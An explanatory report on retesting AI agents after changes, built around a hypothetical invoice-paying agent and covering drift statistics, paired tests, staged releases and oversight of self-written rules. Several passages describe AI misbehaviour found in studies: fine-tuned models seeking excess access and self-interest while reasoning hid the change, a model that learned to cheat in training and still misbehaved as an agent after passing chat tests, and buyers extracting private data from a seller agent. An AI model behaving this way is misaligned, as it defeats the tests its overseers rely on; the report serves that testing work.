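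Testing before release can also delay safety improvements. If the invoice agent has just paid a fraudster, the company will want to repair it the same day, not in four weeks. It can have people approve every payment until the test is finished, so that it doesn't have to release an untested repair or let the faulty agent pay invoices unchecked. The Code similarly allows developers to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are no longer acceptable.

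### Who decides what counts as material

Nearly all of these rules depend on words such as "material", "significant" or "substantial", and developers are the first to judge what they mean. This is reasonable partly because developers know what they changed, often before anybody outside the company has access to the new version. A fixed legal list would also go out of date. Anthropic, for example, dropped some detailed testing rules from its policy because new research can make a specific method obsolete.

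A developer that decides whether its own changes are material has a reason to call them minor if, for example, calling a new tool "material" would mean a month's delay. Williams and Freund describe a similar incentive in Anthropic's earlier policy. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Anthropic itself gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy.

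Williams and Freund also object that under the new policy Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, while outside review of its Risk Reports is required only in narrow cases. Their overall view of the policy improved as they studied it, because they value the added transparency and prefer honest limits to promises that a company would not keep. Since then, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request an outside review. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that company's framework, likewise finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

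The EU Code also leaves the first judgement to developers, but requires them to explain it to the AI Office. They must generally also involve independent evaluators in full assessments, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they can't find anyone qualified. These requirements make it easier to challenge an unreasonable decision not to reassess anything, but only if the regulator learns of the change.

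Some clauses limit this freedom by specifying what a developer must compare the new version with. If ten updates each raise a score by 2 percent, each looks minor compared with the one before, but together they raise it by about 22 percent. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could therefore avoid a new test, deliberately or not. Google DeepMind compares each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so small increases add up until they require another.

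The invoice company can use the same rule. It can list everything that has changed since its last full test, including edits to the instructions, and decide in advance how long the list can get before it must test again. It can also give the decision to someone who is not responsible for getting invoices paid on time.

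## Running the retest and deciding on release

Suppose a change to the invoice agent requires a new test. The old version is still paying invoices, and the company needs to know whether the new one is at least as safe. The retest has seven steps.

1. Record exactly what changed.
2. Make one change at a time where possible.
3. Run the regression set, the fixed collection of known cases.
4. Search afresh for failures that nobody has seen yet.
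5. Compare the results with the old version's, case by case.
6. Decide whether to release the new version, repair it or keep testing.
7. Release it in stages, with the old version ready to take over again.

### Recording and separating the changes

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, defines an agent by its instructions, its tools, its language model (including version and settings) and the program that controls its steps. Changing any of these makes a new agent. The invoice company should record all of them, as well as the agent's saved notes, the supplier list and the barrier's rules. Chishti and colleagues log the time of every test along with the model's name, because a provider can change a model without renaming it.

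Overlapping changes are hard to diagnose. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. The decline had three causes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching bug, and an instruction to write less. Anthropic explains that each affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test set was too narrow. The Decoder reports that a broader test set later showed that the instruction had lowered quality by 3 percent. Anthropic had removed the instruction after four days.

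Changes that will be released together should also be tested together. Anthropic says the instruction caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, so a test of that line alone might have found less. If the invoice company edits the instructions and adds a browser, it should test each change alone to find the cause of any problem, then test both together, because customers will get both. If it switches to a new model, it can't test the changes inside that model separately.

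### Why known cases and a fresh search are both necessary

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends running a small regression set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Testers check whether the new answers still obey the rules, even if the wording differs.

Past failures are hard to turn into tests because rerunning the agent seldom reproduces them. The model's output differs, and the data it read may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that replays a recorded run and executes new code only at chosen points. On six recorded failures, the resulting tests flagged every unrepaired version and accepted the repaired ones. When the replay takes the model's output from the record, it can test a repaired barrier but not a new model, which has to be run live to produce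 its own output.

A regression set can't reveal a strategy that nobody has recorded. The defended KataGo program, for example, beat its old opponents but often lost to a new one that only a fresh search could have found. However, a search doesn't reliably find old weaknesses. If each search had a 70 percent chance of rediscovering the order split into two invoices, about three in ten retests would miss it if it started working again, whereas a regression set would try it every time.

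*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed language models, likewise calls for testing every update on a persistent regression set and a fresh set of cases from changed conditions. Zhou suggests adding reproducible attacks from each search to the regression set.

When the search finds a failure, testers should also run that case on the old version. If the old version fails too, the weakness is already deployed, and delaying the release won't protect anyone from it. The company should also search both versions equally hard, because attacks developed against the new version will tend to make it look worse than the old one.

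### Comparing versions case by case

The drift statistic is the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = (cases with a different outcome) / (all cases)

Suppose the company runs 1,000 invoice cases on both versions of its agent:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 948 | 12 |
| Old version failed | 10 | 30 |

The old version passed 960 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 958. The pass rate falls only from 96.0 to 95.8 percent, but D is 22/1,000, or 2.2 percent, and there are 12 new failures.

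A paired test uses only the 22 cases that changed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, explains the standard version, McNemar's exact test. If neither version is better, each changed case is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 22 such cases would split 12 to 10 or more unevenly about 83 percent of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that the new version is worse overall.

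With 17 losses and 5 gains, that figure would be under 2 percent. A test that compared only the totals, 960 and 948, would give about 20 percent. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both versions process the same easy and difficult invoices.

The paired test counts every failure equally. Suppose four of the 12 new failures are forbidden payments worth 60,000 euros in total, and all ten gains are invoices that the old version paid late. If the test counted only forbidden payments, four losses and no gains would still occur by chance 12.5 percent of the time. Even five new forbidden payments would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A company that blocked a release only when the result was significant could therefore release a version that made 60,000 euros in forbidden payments during the retest.

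It would be better to hold the release and run those four cases another 20 times on each version. If the old version never makes the payment and the new one makes it 15 times, the safeguard has clearly weakened. If each makes it once or twice, the old version probably had the same weakness and the first test missed it by chance.

Grouping similar cases also helps. *CASPER* (2026) cites an argument that testers should look for losses within groups of related cases, because a single changed case is too little evidence about a language model and the overall total leaves out too much detail. If all four forbidden payments involve changed account numbers, and the set has 40 such invoices, the new version fails on 10 percent of that group.

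D can miss serious changes. Abbas and colleagues define the outcome as the kind of action, such as answering or handing the case to a person. If both versions pay an invoice but the new one sends the money to a fraudster's account, the kind of action is the same and D doesn't change. Pass or fail is a better outcome in that case, but it also misses changes among the 30 invoices that both versions failed. The old version may have paid one of them late, and the new one may have paid it to a stranger.

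### How much an unchanged model varies

Some of the 22 changed cases might have changed even if the company had tested the old version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) measured this kind of noise by comparing models with themselves. A model's dispositions are its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would take more access or resources than its task needed. Another language model sorted the answers.

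Kaplan tested 40 configurations of two small open models twice each. The share of acceptable answers typically moved by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. The changes went in both directions, so they averaged only 0.6 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The sorting model, which labeled the answers, accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of it, and when it sorted 600 answers again, it gave 98.5 percent of them the same label. More questions would therefore improve the measurement more than a better sorting model. Extra wordings of the same question help less, because a model tends to answer them alike.

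Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the change a test would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that answered 95 percent of them acceptably, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. Detecting a 5-point change in those models would take 50 to 140 questions. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

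For a paired comparison of N independent cases, the standard error of the change in pass rate is roughly √(D/N), so

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(D/N)

With D at 0.022 and 1,000 cases, the invoice company can detect a change of about 1.3 points. It would need about 6,900 cases to detect a change of half a point. Changes in the rate of rare failures are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

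Kaplan's most surprising result concerns whether the model reasons before it answers, a setting that operators often adjust to save time and money. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them the questions about access and resources. The table shows the change in acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

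| Harmful share of the training advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75 percent harmful advice would have passed with reasoning on, because a few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. If the company tests its agent with reasoning on and later turns it off to speed up payments, it is using an agent it has not tested. Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

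In a preliminary run covering seven traits, harmful training lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the score for self-interest by about 18. Readings of the same model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the company should run both versions on the same server.

These figures come from two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answering chat questions, and Kaplan caused the changes deliberately. An agent that takes dozens of steps might vary more from run to run. The invoice company can measure this variation by running the old version twice before it looks at the new one.

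### Deciding, and releasing in stages

Bhardwaj allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The last matters because a test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. In the invoice example, the 95 percent interval for the change in pass rate runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.7. If the company tolerates a fall of at most one point, the result is inconclusive and the company needs to test more cases.

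Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each kind of risk. In their example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95 percent of its tests, and there must be no security violations. They chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and they say nobody yet knows how to set them well for models that answer differently each time. Abbas and colleagues add that an agent that exceeds the limit on a severe failure should not pass because it did well elsewhere, so ten punctual payments don't make up for four forbidden ones. Abbas and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and they did not test whether using it reduces harm.

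Even a version that passes should not take over every payment at once. Zhou describes a shadow run, in which the new system works alongside the old one and nobody acts on its output. The invoice agent could read the day's real invoices and propose payments without access to the bank. Two weeks without a failure would cover about 400 payments and rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.75 percent. A shadow run also leaves out the effects of the agent's own actions, such as a supplier's reply to its email.

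Next, the company sets conditions for stopping the release and then begins it on a limited scale. Giving the new version a tenth of the payments limits the damage, but faults also take longer to find. If the new version handles four payments a day, a fault that affects one payment in 100 would take 25 working days on average to appear. The company could start with small invoices and increase the share as the record grows. According to InfoQ, after the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual releases and "soak periods", during which a change runs for a while before it spreads further.

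To go back to the old version, the company needs the old model, instructions, tools and barrier rules. It also needs a copy of the agent's notes from before the release, because nobody has tested the old model with notes the new one wrote. The provider may have withdrawn the old model. Going back stops further forbidden payments but doesn't recover money that has left the account.

### When the safeguard itself changes

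Suppose the company adds a rule that a person must approve any two invoices from the same supplier that together exceed 10,000 euros in one week. This would catch the split order, but it would also hold up legitimate invoices from a cleaning company that sends two large ones every Friday. New rules can cause new failures, so the company needs to test them against old cases before relying on them.

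*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, built for agents that write themselves rules after a failure. A program outside the agent's control replays up to three past failures and up to two "protected" cases, which worked before. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures without lowering any score on any replayed case by 0.05 or more.

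Across 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the program accepted 1,244. It rejected 383 based on replays. Of these, 211 fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged a protected case, so a developer who checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

The real number of harmful rules was probably higher, because a test on only two protected cases can easily miss one. If a rule breaks one protected case in ten, two random cases have a 19 percent chance of revealing it, while 22 cases have a 90 percent chance. On one benchmark, where replay was impossible, the program monitored the next three sessions instead and rejected no rules.

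Rules that are harmless alone can also cause trouble together. In one run, the agent at first scored 1.7 points higher than the same agent without the system. By the last quarter, the number of active rules had risen from 13 to 70 and the agent scored 1.6 points lower. A separate check of the whole rule set missed this decline because it looked for large drops in recorded failures, while the decline consisted of small losses across many tasks. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure task success, not safety, and that they never compared their system with one that accepts every rule.

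In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested rules for an actual barrier. A seller agent negotiated with simulated buyers, some of whom tried to obtain private data or waste its time. The system wrote new rules based on the seller's violations and tested each in paired runs, with and without the rule, against three hostile and three harmless buyers. To pass, a rule had to stop at least one violation, leave none unstopped and block no additional safe steps. Only 3 of 26 candidate rules passed, and all 3 concerned privacy.

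Shi and colleagues then tried the rules on 60 buyers they had set aside:

| Rules added to the fixed ones | Hostile negotiations with a violation | Harmless negotiations with a false block | Deals without a violation or false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 0% | 54.4% |
| All 26 candidates | 28.9% | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| The 3 that passed | 31.1% | 0% | 57.8% |

The three tested rules prevented almost as many violations as all 26 and blocked no harmless negotiations. The evidence for the difference in false blocks is weak because it comes from only 45 harmless negotiations, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Shi and colleagues also gave the seller deliberately vulnerable instructions and did not test buyers who adapt to the rules. A buyer who learned which requests are blocked could try a different request.

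The invoice company's split-order rule is easier to check because it needs no language model. A program can apply the rule to all of last year's 10,000 payments and list every payment the rule would have stopped. Only a live test can show what the agent does after the rule stops a payment. For example, it might ask the supplier to wait a week before sending the second invoice.

### The objection that retesting is slow and costly

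Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and a cost of $5 to $15 per run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. The cost depends heavily on the task, but Bhardwaj's own experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about 3 cents per run.

Testers can save many runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the old version passes 95 percent of runs and the company wants to know whether the new one passes only 85 percent. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.15/0.05 = 3 after every failure and by 0.85/0.95 = 0.89 after every pass. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing the decline, the tester concludes "worse" if the ratio reaches 18 and "not worse" if it falls to about 0.105. If the first three runs fail, the verdict is "worse", and if the first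 21 pass, it is "not worse". In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method cut the number of runs by 78 percent. It saves less when failures are rare. To tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100, the company would still need about 250 runs without a failure.

The broader answer is to match the test to the harm a change could do. Zhou proposes a full regression test and search for attacks when a company changes its model provider or gives a system new functions, and a smaller set of cases for minor edits. For the invoice agent, the tiers could look like this:

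| Change | Possible harm | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the weekly report | A confusing report | The cases about reports |
| New sentence in the payment instructions | Forbidden payments that the barrier cannot recognise | The whole regression set and a short search |
| A browser or a new model | Payments that bypass the barrier | The whole set, a full search, outside testers and a staged release |

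Tiers have a weakness because somebody has to estimate the harm before seeing any results. Anthropic's instruction to write less, for example, would have looked like a minor edit. Zhou also notes that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations. The framework gives no thresholds, so two companies could put the same change in different tiers.

### The objection that developers learn to pass the test

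A company that tests its agent on the same 1,000 invoices before every release will gradually fit the agent to them, even if nobody intends to cheat, because it keeps the edits that raise the score. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

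One remedy is to hold back some cases that the developers never see. If the agent passes 99 percent of the familiar invoices and 93 percent of the held-back ones, and both came from the same pool, much of the 6-point gap is probably due to fitting the agent to the familiar cases. But with only 200 held-back cases, the 93 percent has a margin of about 3.5 points either way. Held-back cases also lose their value once developers learn which ones failed and repair the agent accordingly. Those cases then belong in the regression set, and the company needs new ones. And if the same people wrote both sets, neither will include a fraud they haven't thought of.

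Outside testers are more likely to think of frauds that the company's own testers would miss. A former accounts clerk, for example, might try a credit note that cancels the wrong invoice. But outsiders have limited time, may not know which payments are normal for the company, and can test only what the company gives them access to. Their report also covers only the version they tested, which the company may have changed since.

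The company can also retire a test once the agent has trained on its cases or the cases have become public. This makes progress harder to track, because a drop from 96 percent on the old test to 94 percent on the new one may only mean that the new test is harder. Running both tests on the same version of the agent at least once shows how far apart the scores are, though the gap could differ for the next version. The retired cases can stay in the regression set. Passing them is no longer much evidence of how the agent will handle unfamiliar invoices, but a new failure still means that the agent can no longer do something it could do before.
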